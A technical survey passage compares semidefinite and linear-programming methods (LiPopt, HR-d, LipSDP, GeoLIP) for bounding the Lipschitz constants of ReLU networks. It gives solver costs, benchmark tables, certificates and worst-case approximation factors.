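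This system is usually dense because the condition $M\succeq0$ links all entries of the matrix. In a linear program, each unknown has its own nonnegativity condition, so two equations interact only if they share an unknown. For example, LiPopt's degree-2 program for the MNIST network with 100 neurons has only about 3.5 million nonzero coefficients, whereas a dense system for its 392,055 equations would take 1.2 terabytes. Linear programs can therefore be much larger, although their bounds may be weaker.

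### First-order, low-rank and GPU solvers

First-order methods avoid the large linear system. One of them, the alternating direction method of multipliers, repeatedly solves simple linear equations and projects a matrix onto the set of positive semidefinite matrices, which takes one eigenvalue decomposition. Each step takes little computation, but accuracy improves slowly. *On the numerical solution of Lasserre relaxations of unconstrained binary quadratic optimization* (2024) therefore combines this method with an interior-point solver.

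Low-rank solvers save more by writing the moment matrix as $M=RR^\top$, where $R$ has only a few columns. When the relaxation is exact, a single optimal point gives a rank-1 solution. The matrices in the certificate then tend to have high rank, so the factorization helps only on the moment side. Turning the result into a valid bound requires the multipliers and the eigenvalue correction above.

*A Low-rank Augmented Lagrangian Method for Polyhedral–SDP and Moment-SOS Relaxations* (Hou, Tang and Toh, 2025) presents such a solver, RiNNAL-POP. It builds equations of the type that make $M$ singular directly into $R$, so they hold by construction. The results below are from a workstation without a GPU, with a time limit of one hour. Most of these relaxations also require certain moments to be nonnegative.

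| Problem at order 2 | Variables | Rows of $M$ | Equations | Largest relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-4 polynomial on a ball | 80 | 3,321 | 3.6 million | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 6 minutes |
| Portfolio selection | 80 | 3,321 | 4.1 million | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 31 minutes |
| Quadratic with 0-or-1 variables | 60 | 1,891 | 1.3 million | $4\times10^{-7}$ | 9 minutes |
| Splitting a graph into equal halves | 60 | 1,891 | 1.4 million | $3\times10^{-4}$ | stopped at 1 hour |

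These programs are far too large for standard interior-point methods, but most of them have no localizing matrices for inequalities, and the ReLU problem has many. When Hou and colleagues included such matrices in a problem with only 21 variables, their solver took 31 minutes and an interior-point solver took 107. The order-2 bound was 1.05 percent from the true minimum. An order-1 relaxation with added linear conditions on products of variables came within 0.56 percent in 0.3 seconds. For ReLU networks, this suggests adding well-chosen conditions on products at order 1, such as $u_1u_2\le0$ in the dead-zone example, before raising the order.

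Solvers that run on graphics processors (GPUs) have solved problems with far larger matrices. In *Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2024) solved max-cut relaxations with 10 million rows in 10 to 60 seconds on one GPU. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that the same solver has handled certain programs with 170 million rows within minutes. In *cuHALLaR*, Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025) solved a matrix-completion problem with over 8 million rows and 300 million equations to a relative accuracy of $10^{-5}$ in 142 seconds.

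These problems have very sparse data and low-rank solutions. The max-cut relaxation, for example, has one equation per row, which sets that row's diagonal entry to 1. For a network with one hidden layer and free slopes, the order-1 relaxation in the largest-coordinate norm can be written in the same form, with $t_k$ and $2s_j-1$ as variables. At order 2 the moment matrix contains many copies of the same moment, and keeping them equal takes millions of equations even for 80 variables.

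Quantum algorithms could in theory scale better with problem size. For order $k$ in $n$ variables, Stilck França and Mai obtain a running time that grows like $n^k$ under restrictive assumptions, compared with $n^{3k}$ for a similar classical method. However, halving the error multiplies the quantum running time by 16 to 32.

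## How tightness and running time change with the order

Raising the degree $k$ of LiPopt's certificates or the order $d$ of HR-$d$ can tighten the bound but increases the running time. Published experiments on neural networks cover degrees 2 to 4 and orders 1 and 2. All the experiments below measure inputs in the largest-coordinate norm.

The true Lipschitz constants of most test networks are unknown, so experimenters compare each upper bound with a lower bound obtained by sampling. The gap between the two bounds is at least as large as the upper bound's excess over the true constant. A slower method that lowers the upper bound by 40 percent of the gap therefore removes at least 40 percent of that excess.

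### Raising the degree of LiPopt

Latorre and colleagues tested LiPopt on random networks with one or two hidden layers. They limited how many neurons in the next layer each neuron connected to, drew the remaining weights uniformly from an interval around zero, and averaged the bounds over 10 networks for each width and sparsity. Their computer had a quad-core 2.8 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory. For comparison, they solved Shor's relaxation of the same problem with free slopes.

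At the lowest degree that gives any bound (2 for one hidden layer, 3 for two), LiPopt was competitive with the semidefinite bound, especially on the deeper networks. One degree higher, its bound was better in every configuration tested. LiPopt's running time depended strongly on the number of connections, while the semidefinite program's depended only on the number of neurons.

For their pruned MNIST network, which has hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, the bounds for the score for the digit 8 were:

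| Method | Bound | Excess over the sampling bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 50,000 inputs | 84.2 | – |
| LiPopt-4 | 88.3 | 5% |
| LiPopt-3 | 94.6 | 12% |
| Shor's relaxation, free slopes | 98.8 | 17% |
| Layer product | 691.5 | 721% |

The true constant of this network lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so LiPopt-4 overestimates it by at most 5 percent. The formal constant lies in the same interval, so ignoring the biases increases the constant by at most 5 percent here. Latorre and colleagues give no running times for this network, so it is unknown how much longer degree 4 takes than degree 3.

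LiPopt does much worse on unpruned networks. In *HiQ-Lip*, He and Xiao (2025) ran LiPopt-2 on fully connected MNIST networks with one hidden layer, using a computer with 32 GB of memory. They sampled 200,000 inputs to compute the lower bounds.

| Hidden neurons | Sampling bound | LiPopt-2 | Ratio | Time for LiPopt-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 112.04 | 158.49 | 1.41 | 1,544 s |
| 16 | 176.74 | 260.48 | 1.47 | 1,592 s |
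| 64 | 232.89 | 448.62 | 1.93 | 1,855 s |
| 128 | 272.94 | 751.76 | 2.75 | 2,076 s |
| 256 | 333.99 | 1,088.12 | 3.26 | 2,731 s |

For the two smallest networks, He and Xiao also tried every activation pattern and obtained formal constants of 112.04 and 176.76. The sampling bounds are therefore nearly exact for these networks, and all of LiPopt-2's excess, 41 and 47 percent, comes from the low degree. For 256 neurons, an order-1 semidefinite program with free slopes gave an upper bound of 449.60 on the formal constant, so LiPopt-2's bound was at least 2.4 times the formal constant.

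The running time grows slowly with the width because pairs of inputs dominate the linear program. The 784 inputs produce 1.23 million products of degree at most 2, and with path cliques each hidden neuron adds 3,141 more. Increasing the width from 8 to 256 neurons multiplies the number of products by 1.6 and the time by 1.8. For networks with two to four hidden layers of 64 neurons, He and Xiao obtained no LiPopt bound within a reasonable time, which they put at about 20 hours.

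### Linear and semidefinite programs on the same networks

Chen and colleagues ran HR-$d$ and LiPopt on the same random networks, using Latorre and colleagues' code for LiPopt. They solved the linear programs with Gurobi and the semidefinite programs with MOSEK, on a laptop with a 2.3 GHz quad-core processor and 8 GB of memory.

The notation (80, 80) means a network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, and (40, 40, 10) means one with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons. The nonzero weights lie in a band around the diagonal of the weight matrix. The width of this band sets what the paper calls sparsity, so a higher sparsity means more connections. The next table gives bounds on the global Lipschitz constant, with solver times in brackets, for one random network at each setting.

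| Network | Sparsity | Sampling | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 | HR-2 or HR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 80) | 20 | 1.05 | 1.55 (2.4 s) | 1.43 (128 s) | HR-2: 1.45 (3.1 s) |
| (80, 80) | 40 | 1.56 | 2.86 (10 s) | out of memory | HR-2: 2.05 (7.8 s) |
| (80, 80) | 60 | 1.65 | 3.85 (21 s) | out of memory | HR-2: 2.41 (8.6 s) |
| (80, 80) | 80 | 1.86 | 4.68 (71 s) | out of memory | HR-2: 2.68 (9.8 s) |
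| (40, 40, 10) | 20 | 0.20 | 0.56 (3.8 s) | 0.29 (322 s) | HR-1: 0.50 (271 s) |
| (40, 40, 10) | 40 | 0.48 | 1.68 (4.8 s) | 0.85 (28,034 s) | HR-1: 1.16 (166 s) |
| (40, 40, 10) | 60 | 0.61 | 3.01 (7.9 s) | out of memory | HR-1: 1.82 (175 s) |
| (40, 40, 10) | 80 | 0.62 | 3.57 (6.3 s) | out of memory | HR-1: 2.05 (174 s) |

With one hidden layer, which method is better depends on the density of the network. As the sparsity rises from 20 to 80, the LiPopt-3 bound grows from 1.5 to 2.5 times the sampling bound, while the HR-2 bound stays between 1.3 and 1.5 times. The running time of LiPopt-3 grows by a factor of 29, and that of HR-2 by only 3. At sparsity 80, HR-2 is seven times faster and much tighter. Averaged over 10 networks per setting, LiPopt-3 gave slightly smaller bounds than HR-2 at sparsities 10 and 20 and was faster only at 10.

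LiPopt-4 runs out of memory because its linear program is too large. For a fully connected (80, 80) network with path cliques, degree 3 allows 2.8 million products and degree 4 allows 146 million. With 8 GB of memory, degree 4 leaves 55 bytes per product, and a product of four factors can expand into as many as 16 monomials.

On the networks with two hidden layers, HR-1 is tighter than LiPopt-3 but takes 20 to 70 times as long. Most of this time goes into the small matrices for the cubic terms of the objective. The (40, 40, 10) network needs 16,000 of them. The number of these matrices does not depend on how many weights are zero, and the sparsest network took the longest.

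At sparsity 40, LiPopt-4 gives 0.85 for the deeper network, and HR-1 gives 1.16. LiPopt-4's value is an upper bound on the formal constant, so at least 0.31 of HR-1's bound is relaxation error. HR-1 uses the biases and LiPopt-4 does not, but here LiPopt-4's higher degree helped more than HR-1's exact description of the slopes.

Chen and colleagues also compared HR-2 with Shor's relaxation of the exact problem. For the global constants of random networks with one hidden layer, the two bounds were almost equal. For local constants on a region of radius 0.1, HR-2 was strictly tighter at sparsities above 40, and it took about five times as long as Shor's relaxation. With two hidden layers, HR-2 gave tighter bounds than HR-1 on local constants in the same range of sparsities and took about three times as long.

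HR-2 also improves the dead-zone network's bound far more on inputs from $-2$ to 2 than on inputs from $-10$ to 10. On a large region, a neuron's input can be far from zero on either side, and the constraints that link it to the slope become much weaker in the relaxation.

### A trained network with 500 hidden neurons

The largest network in these experiments is the fully connected MNIST classifier with 500 hidden neurons. Chen and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a single class score, both over the ball of radius 10 that stands in for the whole input space and over a local region.

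| Method | Global bound | Time | Local bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 9.69 | – | 8.20 | – |
| HR-2 | 14.56 | 12,246 s | 12.70 | 20,596 s |
| Shor's relaxation | 17.85 | 2,869 s | 16.07 | 4,217 s |
| LiPopt-3 | out of memory | – | out of memory | – |

HR-2 took 3.4 hours for the global bound and 5.7 hours for the local one, compared with 48 and 70 minutes for Shor's relaxation. Here HR-2 lowered the global bound by 18 percent, unlike on the random networks, so the size of the region can't fully explain when order 2 helps. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the small size of the random networks.

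The constant on the ball lies between 9.69 and 14.56, so even HR-2, the better bound, may overestimate it by as much as 50 percent. For the pruned network of Latorre and colleagues, LiPopt-4 overestimated the constant by at most 5 percent. Sparse networks allow higher-degree certificates, which give tighter bounds.

### The price of a tighter bound

The tables above show how much extra time each improvement took. The last column of the next table gives the share of the gap between the first method's bound and the sampling lower bound that the second method closed.

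| Change of method | Network | Time multiplied by | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor to HR-2 | MNIST, 500 neurons, global | 4.3 | 40% |
| Shor to HR-2 | MNIST, 500 neurons, local | 4.9 | 43% |
| LiPopt-3 to LiPopt-4 | (80, 80), sparsity 20 | 52 | 24% |
| LiPopt-3 to LiPopt-4 | (40, 40, 10), sparsity 20 | 84 | 75% |
| LiPopt-3 to LiPopt-4 | (40, 40, 10), sparsity 40 | 5,800 | 69% |
| LiPopt-3 to HR-2 | (80, 80), sparsity 20 | 1.3 | 20% |
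| LiPopt-3 to HR-2 | (80, 80), sparsity 80 | 0.14 | 71% |
| LiPopt-3 to HR-1 | (40, 40, 10), sparsity 40 | 34 | 43% |

HR-2 takes a fairly consistent four to five times as long as Shor's relaxation, because it keeps the same large order-1 matrix and adds only small ones. The slowdown from raising LiPopt's degree varies much more. On the deeper network, it rose from a factor of 84 to 5,800 when the sparsity doubled from 20 to 40, and the higher-degree run at sparsity 40 took 7.8 hours for a network with 50 hidden neurons.

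For the sparse (80, 80) network, HR-2 was the better choice under almost any time limit, because LiPopt-4 took 41 times as long and lowered the bound only from 1.45 to 1.43. For the sparsest (40, 40, 10) network, LiPopt-4 was clearly better than HR-1, since it took only slightly longer and gave a bound of 0.29 instead of 0.50.

Chen and colleagues did not test orders above 2, which bring no improvement for the dead-zone network, or larger cliques, which do.

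### How many inputs the bounds certify

A tighter Lipschitz bound certifies more inputs. Chen and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 80 input dimensions. They trained an (80, 80) network to separate two classes of points, one near the sphere of radius 1 and the other near the sphere of radius 2.

They computed one bound $L$ for the box in which every coordinate lies between $-3$ and 3, then drew a million random points with coordinates between $-2.9$ and 2.9. Changing any of these points by at most $\varepsilon \le 0.1$ keeps it in the larger box, so a point $x$ counts as certified if $|f(x)|>\varepsilon L$. The table also includes the MNIST network with 500 neurons, for which they used all 10,000 test images.

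| Radius | Artificial problem, LiPopt-3 | Artificial problem, HR-2 | MNIST, HR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.03% | 87.51% | 98.80% |
| 0.02 | 37.84% | 75.02% | 97.24% |
| 0.03 | 4.78% | 62.46% | 95.16% |
| 0.04 | 0.15% | 49.89% | 92.84% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 37.22% | 90.18% |
| 0.08 | 0% | 2.75% | 78.34% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0.12% | 67.63% |

The shares for the artificial problem also give an estimate of the ratio between the two bounds. Whether a point passes depends only on the product $\varepsilon L$, so equal shares imply equal products. LiPopt-3 certified 37.84 percent at radius 0.02, and HR-2 certified 37.22 percent at 0.05. LiPopt-3 certified 0.15 percent at 0.04, and HR-2 certified 0.12 percent at 0.10. The shares in each pair are nearly equal, which implies that LiPopt-3's bound was about 2.5 times HR-2's, so HR-2 gave every point a certified radius about 2.5 times as large.

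These shares describe random points in a box, not the training data. If the random points were drawn uniformly, their typical Euclidean distance from the origin was about 15, while all the training points were at distances near 1 or 2.

For MNIST, Chen and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of the score difference for each of the 45 pairs of classes. HR-2 gave values between 7.36 and 10.23. An image is certified if the score of its own class exceeds every other score by more than $\varepsilon$ times the constant for that pair. If each constant took as long as the local bound above, the 45 programs needed about 11 days of solver time. A separate program for every image and every competing class would mean 90,000 programs, or almost 60 years at the same speed.

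Using one region for all images loosens the bounds. Chen and colleagues let every pixel vary between $-2$ and 2, although pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most 0.1. A box from $-0.1$ to 1.1 would have been enough, and a smaller box can only tighten the relaxation.

The high shares on MNIST are due in large part to the network's training. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang trained it in 2018 with a penalty on a semidefinite bound of the same kind, which keeps the constants small. Its sampling bound was 9.69, while the conventionally trained 256-neuron network that He and Xiao tested had a gradient norm of at least 334. The penalty may not account for all of this factor of 34, because the two networks may also scale their inputs or outputs differently. Still, a better relaxation usually lowers a bound by a much smaller factor.

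### What the measurements leave open

When the exact Lipschitz constant is unknown, a gap between the sampled lower bound and the upper bound could come from either one. For the (40, 40, 10) network at sparsity 80, sampling gives 0.62 and HR-1 gives 2.05, so HR-1 could be nearly exact or too large by a factor of up to 3.3. He and Xiao's results for 8 and 16 neurons show that sampling can be very accurate for small networks, but there is no such check for the MNIST network with 500 neurons.

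The HR-$d$ and Shor bounds that Chen and colleagues call global hold only on the ball of radius 10, while LiPopt's bounds hold for all inputs. This restriction causes no problem for images, whose pixel values lie well inside the ball. It still affects the comparison with LiPopt, because a smaller ball can lower the HR-$d$ and Shor bounds but not LiPopt's global bounds.

Chen and colleagues report only the solver's running time, not the time needed to set up the optimization problem, which can be long. For the MNIST network, they rewrote their code in Julia to speed up the computation. They also made LiPopt faster by turning off an unnecessary final step in Gurobi. Their times are not directly comparable with those of He and Xiao, who used a different computer and do not say which steps they timed.

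The out-of-memory entries reflect the limits of a laptop with 8 GB of memory in 2020. A linear program with 146 million unknowns is large but within reach of a modern server, and LiPopt-4 might give good bounds on the dense (80, 80) networks.

Network size is the most serious limitation. The largest network with a published Lipschitz bound from a moment relaxation beyond order 1 appears to be the 2020 MNIST network, with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons. Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found nothing larger. By contrast, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) includes LipSDP-type Euclidean bounds for random networks with up to 25 layers of 60 neurons.

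Scaling was also a main concern for the NeurIPS reviewers of Chen and colleagues' paper. One saw "tremendous challenges" in reaching networks of practical size, while another considered small networks acceptable because verifying a network is much harder than training it. The area chair asked how long the method would take on standard image classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet.

A classifier that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. By a rough calculation, the order-1 matrix of HR-$d$ for such a classifier would have more than 301,000 rows and take about 725 GB to store, even before counting any neurons. MOSEK can handle only about one-sixtieth as many rows.

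## LipSDP and other first-order semidefinite bounds

HR-$d$ needs two variables for every input value, so it can't handle classifiers of ordinary photographs. LipSDP uses much smaller programs because it ignores the biases and uses only the lowest order of the hierarchy. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) developed it for the Euclidean norm in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*.

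### The matrix inequality for one hidden layer

Let $f(x)=c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+b)$, and let $h=x-y$ be the difference between two inputs. Neuron $j$, with incoming weights $a_j$, then receives a value that differs by $a_j^\top h$ between the two inputs. Call the difference in its output $v_j$. The average slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so $v_j$ lies between 0 and $a_j^\top h$. One quadratic inequality expresses this, whatever the sign of $a_j^\top h$:

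$$v_j\,(a_j^\top h-v_j)\ge0.$$

The network's output differs by $c^\top v$. LipSDP looks for a small number $\rho$ and one multiplier $\tau_j\ge0$ per neuron such that

$$\rho\|h\|^2-(c^\top v)^2-2\sum_j\tau_j\,v_j(a_j^\top h-v_j)\ \ge\ 0$$

for all vectors $h$ and $v$. For differences that the network can produce, every term of the sum is nonnegative, so $(c^\top v)^2\le\rho\|h\|^2$ and $\sqrt\rho$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The left side is a quadratic form in $h$ and $v$. It is nonnegative for all $h$ and $v$ exactly when

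$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho I&-A^\top T\\-TA&2T-cc^\top\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad T=\mathrm{diag}(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n).$$

The matrix is linear in $\rho$ and the multipliers, so minimizing $\rho$ is a semidefinite program. For the MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, the matrix has 1,284 rows and the program has 501 unknowns.

If an activation function has slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the inequality becomes $(v_j-\alpha a_j^\top h)(\beta a_j^\top h-v_j)\ge0$. LipSDP therefore also applies to the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which have no exact polynomial description.

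For a network with several outputs, an output matrix $C$ replaces $c^\top$, and $C^\top C$ replaces $cc^\top$. The resulting $L$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of class scores, so the difference between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L$ times the distance between the inputs. One semidefinite program covers all 45 pairs of MNIST classes, although a separate bound for each pair can be tighter.

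### The example networks

For the ramp network, both neurons have incoming weight 1, and the output difference is $v_1-v_2$. With both multipliers equal to 1, LipSDP's certificate is

$$h^2-(v_1-v_2)^2=2v_1(h-v_1)+2v_2(h-v_2)+(h-v_1-v_2)^2.$$

The bound is 1, which is exact. For the dead-zone network, the second neuron has incoming weight $-1$, and the best multipliers are 2:

$$4h^2-(v_1-v_2)^2=4v_1(h-v_1)+4v_2(-h-v_2)+(2h-v_1+v_2)^2+2(v_1+v_2)^2.$$

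This proves a bound of 2. No choice of multipliers gives a smaller bound, because the differences $h=1$, $v_1=1$, $v_2=-1$ satisfy both slope inequalities and give an output difference of 2. Only the biases of the dead-zone network prevent it from producing these differences, and the matrix inequality contains only weights. The shifted-identity network has the same weights, so it gets the same bound.

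The excess can grow without limit as the number of neurons increases. In the earlier example of $d$ neurons with alternating outgoing weights, LipSDP returns $d/2$ for any choice of biases, but the true constant is 0 when all biases are equal.

LipSDP ignores the signs of neurons' outputs as well as the biases. Kuang and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x))$, which is zero everywhere because the outer neuron never receives a positive number. A method that compares only differences does not use the sign of the inner neuron's output, so its bound is at least one million.

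### Deeper networks

For $m$ hidden layers, let $v_i$ be the vector of output differences of layer $i$, with $v_0=h$. Each neuron again contributes one inequality, now with $A_iv_{i-1}$ as the difference in what the layer receives. For two hidden layers the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho I&-A_1^\top T_1&0\\-T_1A_1&2T_1&-A_2^\top T_2\\0&-T_2A_2&2T_2-cc^\top\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The gradient polynomial has degree $m+1$, but all terms in LipSDP have degree 2 because the differences $v_i$ serve as intermediate values in the forward direction, as the backpropagated values in HR-$d$ do in the backward direction. Adding layers enlarges the matrix but does not require a higher order, whereas LiPopt needs certificates whose degree grows with the depth.

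### The variants, and an invalid one

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions. LipSDP-Neuron is the program above, with one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, so it has fewer unknowns but cannot undo a bad scaling of individual neurons. For the ramp network written as $\tfrac1{10}\mathrm{ReLU}(10x+10)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, the layer product is 10.1, LipSDP-Layer gives 5.05, and LipSDP-Neuron gives 1, as before.

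LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate version. It assumes that for any two neurons $i$ and $j$, $v_i-v_j$ lies between 0 and the difference between the changes in their inputs, $(a_i-a_j)^\top h$. A similar rule holds for the outputs of two neurons at one input, since both apply the same function. The assumption is false for differences between two inputs, because the two neurons can start from different points on the ReLU's graph.

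Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. In their counterexample, one neuron's input rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and its output doesn't change, while another's input rises from 0 to 1 and its output rises by 1. Subtracting the second neuron's change from the first's gives 0.5 for the inputs and $-1$ for the outputs, but the rule would require the output difference to lie between 0 and 0.5.

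Both neurons of the ramp network always receive the same change, so the false rule forces $v_1=v_2$. Under that rule the output could not change, so LipSDP-Network accepts any positive $\rho$ as a bound, even though the output rises by 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$. Pauli and colleagues used a network of the same form, with hyperbolic tangents, that approximates a cosine. Its Lipschitz constant is about 1, yet LipSDP-Network also accepts arbitrarily small bounds for it.

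LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer do not use the false rule, and their bounds are valid. From here on, LipSDP means LipSDP-Neuron.

In experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues on MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods. Its bounds were close to the norm of the product of all weight matrices, which the researchers treat as a lower bound on the true constant. For a ReLU network, that norm is the size of the gradient when every neuron is on. It is always a lower bound on the formal constant, but it can exceed the true constant if no input turns on every neuron, as in the dead-zone network, where it is 2. The comparison therefore suggests that LipSDP's bounds were close to the formal constants of these networks.

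### LipSDP as an order-1 certificate

LipSDP compares two inputs and never mentions gradients, but for one hidden layer it solves the same problem as the moment-SOS hierarchy at order 1 with free slopes. In the Euclidean norm, the best step $t$ points along the gradient, so the variables $t$ drop out. The square of the formal constant is the maximum of

$$s^\top G\,s,\qquad G=\mathrm{diag}(c)\,AA^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(c),$$

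over slopes $s_j$ equal to 0 or 1. An order-1 certificate for the bound $\rho$ consists of multipliers $\mu_j$ for the equations $s_j-s_j^2=0$ such that

$$\rho-s^\top Gs-\sum_j\mu_j(s_j-s_j^2)$$

is a sum of squares. The substitution $\mu_j=2\rho c_j^2/\tau_j$ turns LipSDP's matrix inequality into this condition and back again, once one removes any neurons with outgoing weight 0. The two programs therefore have the same optimal value. Wang and colleagues proved the equality in another way, by showing that LipSDP is the dual of an order-1 relaxation.

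With a single input the correspondence is immediate. Setting $v_1=s_1h$ and $v_2=-s_2h$ in the dead-zone identity and dividing by $h^2$ gives

$$4-(s_1+s_2)^2=4(s_1-s_1^2)+4(s_2-s_2^2)+(2-s_1-s_2)^2+2(s_1-s_2)^2,$$

which is a Putinar certificate for the squared slope.

In the gradient form, the matrix has one row per neuron plus one extra row, regardless of the number of inputs, because the inputs enter only through the products in $AA^\top$. With one hidden layer of 500 neurons and a 224 by 224 colour image as input, the matrix has 501 rows, compared with more than 301,000 for HR-$d$.

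For networks with one input and one hidden layer, LipSDP equals the formal constant, as LiPopt-2 does. With more inputs, LipSDP can exceed the formal constant. For example, the network of three neurons that computes the largest of three inputs minus the smallest has a formal constant of $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ in the Euclidean norm, but LipSDP gives 1.5. The relaxation replaces the two possible states of each neuron with vectors of length 1, and here the optimum places the three vectors 120 degrees apart, which no choice of three on/off states can reproduce.

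### The largest-coordinate norm

For inputs measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the steps $t_k$ remain as variables. For one hidden layer, the problem is to maximize $t^\top A^\top\mathrm{diag}(c)\,s$ with $t_k=\pm1$ and $s_j\in\{0,1\}$. Substituting $s_j=(1+\sigma_j)/2$ with $\sigma_j=\pm1$ turns every variable into a sign. The moment matrix of the order-1 relaxation then has one row for each input, one for each neuron and one for the constant 1, and the only equality constraints set its diagonal entries to 1.

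Wang and colleagues call their implementation GeoLIP. They show that the program Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used in 2018 to train the 500-neuron MNIST network is the same relaxation up to notation. The semidefinite baseline in Latorre and colleagues' experiments, Shor's relaxation with free slopes, also belongs to this family.

For the network that computes the largest input minus the smallest, this relaxation gives $\tfrac32\sqrt3\approx2.60$. The formal constant is 2, and LiPopt-2 gives 3.

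Converting LipSDP's Euclidean bound to the largest-coordinate norm multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for MNIST. How loose the converted bound is depends on the gradient. For the linear function with gradient $(3,-4)$, the converted bound is $5\sqrt2\approx7.07$ and the correct constant is 7. For a gradient with only one nonzero entry among 784, the converted bound is 28 times too large.

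For deeper networks, GeoLIP uses the same inequalities between differences as LipSDP, but replaces the condition on $\|h\|$ with $h_k^2\le1$ for each coordinate. The following results are for the digit-8 score of MNIST networks, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

| Hidden layers | Sampling | GeoLIP | LiPopt-2 | Layer product | Time, GeoLIP | Time, LiPopt-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 16 neurons | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 | 22 s | 1,572 s |
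| One, 256 neurons | 306.98 | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 | 71 s | 2,690 s |
| Seven, 64 neurons each | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | – | 82 million | 330 s | – |

GeoLIP's bound was 29 percent below LiPopt-2's for 16 neurons and 58 percent below it for 256, and GeoLIP took a small fraction of the time. For 16 neurons the formal constant is 175.24, so GeoLIP's bound was 6 percent too high. On the deep network its bound was nearly 10,000 times smaller than the layer product but still 7.4 times the sampled value. Sampling may greatly underestimate the constant there, so it is unclear how much of this gap is due to GeoLIP.

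Wang and colleagues also solved the one-layer problems in certificate form. The bounds agreed, as expected from duality, but for 256 neurons the certificate form took 976 seconds instead of 71.

### How loose the relaxation can be

For networks with one hidden layer, the order-1 bound is at most a fixed multiple of the formal constant, regardless of network size. In the Euclidean norm, this multiple is $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.253$. The proof rounds the relaxation's solution to on/off states.

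The solution assigns a unit vector $u_i$ to every sign variable. One draws a random direction $g$ and gives variable $i$ the sign of $g^\top u_i$. Two variables get the same sign if $g$ falls on the same side of both vectors, which is likely when the angle between them is small. The average product of their signs is

$$E[\sigma_i\sigma_j]=\frac2\pi\arcsin(u_i^\top u_j).$$

Let $X$ be the matrix with entries $u_i^\top u_j$. The series $\arcsin x=x+\tfrac{x^3}6+\dots$ has only nonnegative coefficients, and entrywise positive integer powers of a positive semidefinite matrix are positive semidefinite. Applying the arcsine to every entry of $X$ therefore adds a positive semidefinite matrix to $X$. The objective's matrix is also positive semidefinite, so the expected objective value at the random signs is at least $2/\pi$ times the relaxation's value. Some activation pattern does at least as well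 as this average. Since the objective is the squared gradient norm, taking the square root gives the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$.

In the largest-coordinate norm, the objective's matrix is not positive semidefinite, so the excess of the arcsine over $X$ could reduce the average. Jean-Louis Krivine's 1979 argument replaces the vectors for the steps and the neurons with new unit vectors whose inner products are $\sin(\kappa\,u_i^\top w_j)$, where $u_i$ belongs to a step and $w_j$ to a neuron. This is possible for $\kappa=\ln(1+\sqrt2)$. The arcsine then cancels the sine, and the product of a step's sign and a neuron's sign averages exactly $\tfrac{2\kappa}\pi u_i^\top w_j$, which gives a factor of $\pi/(2\kappa)\approx1.782$.

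The best possible factor in this second case is Grothendieck's constant. Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1956 that a finite factor exists. The constant's exact value was still unknown when Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022, but it has been known since 2011 to be strictly below Krivine's value.

Efficient algorithms are unlikely to have better worst-case guarantees. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem that improving on $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ is NP-hard for the matrix norm that corresponds to the Euclidean case. For the largest-coordinate norm, a 2009 theorem shows that improving on Grothendieck's constant is NP-hard under the unique games conjecture, an assumption about the hardness of a certain kind of constraint problem. Both results also apply to formal Lipschitz constants, because some networks have a formal constant equal to such a matrix norm. This happens when neurons come in pairs with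 equal incoming and opposite outgoing weights, so that the difference of each pair's slopes ranges from $-1$ to 1.

These factors apply to the formal constant of networks with one hidden layer. The dead-zone network's bound of 2 is twice the true constant, and no such factor can hold for true constants in general, because the true constant can be 0 while the bound is positive. The hardness results do not rule out better bounds on particular networks.

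### Running times

Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP with the solver MOSEK on a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Network | Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| One hidden layer | 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |
| 50 layers of 100 | 5,000 | 87 s | 26 s |
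| 500 layers of 100 | 50,000 | 708 s | 216 s |

HR-2 took 3.4 hours on its 500-neuron network. The comparison is rough because the norms, networks and computers differ.

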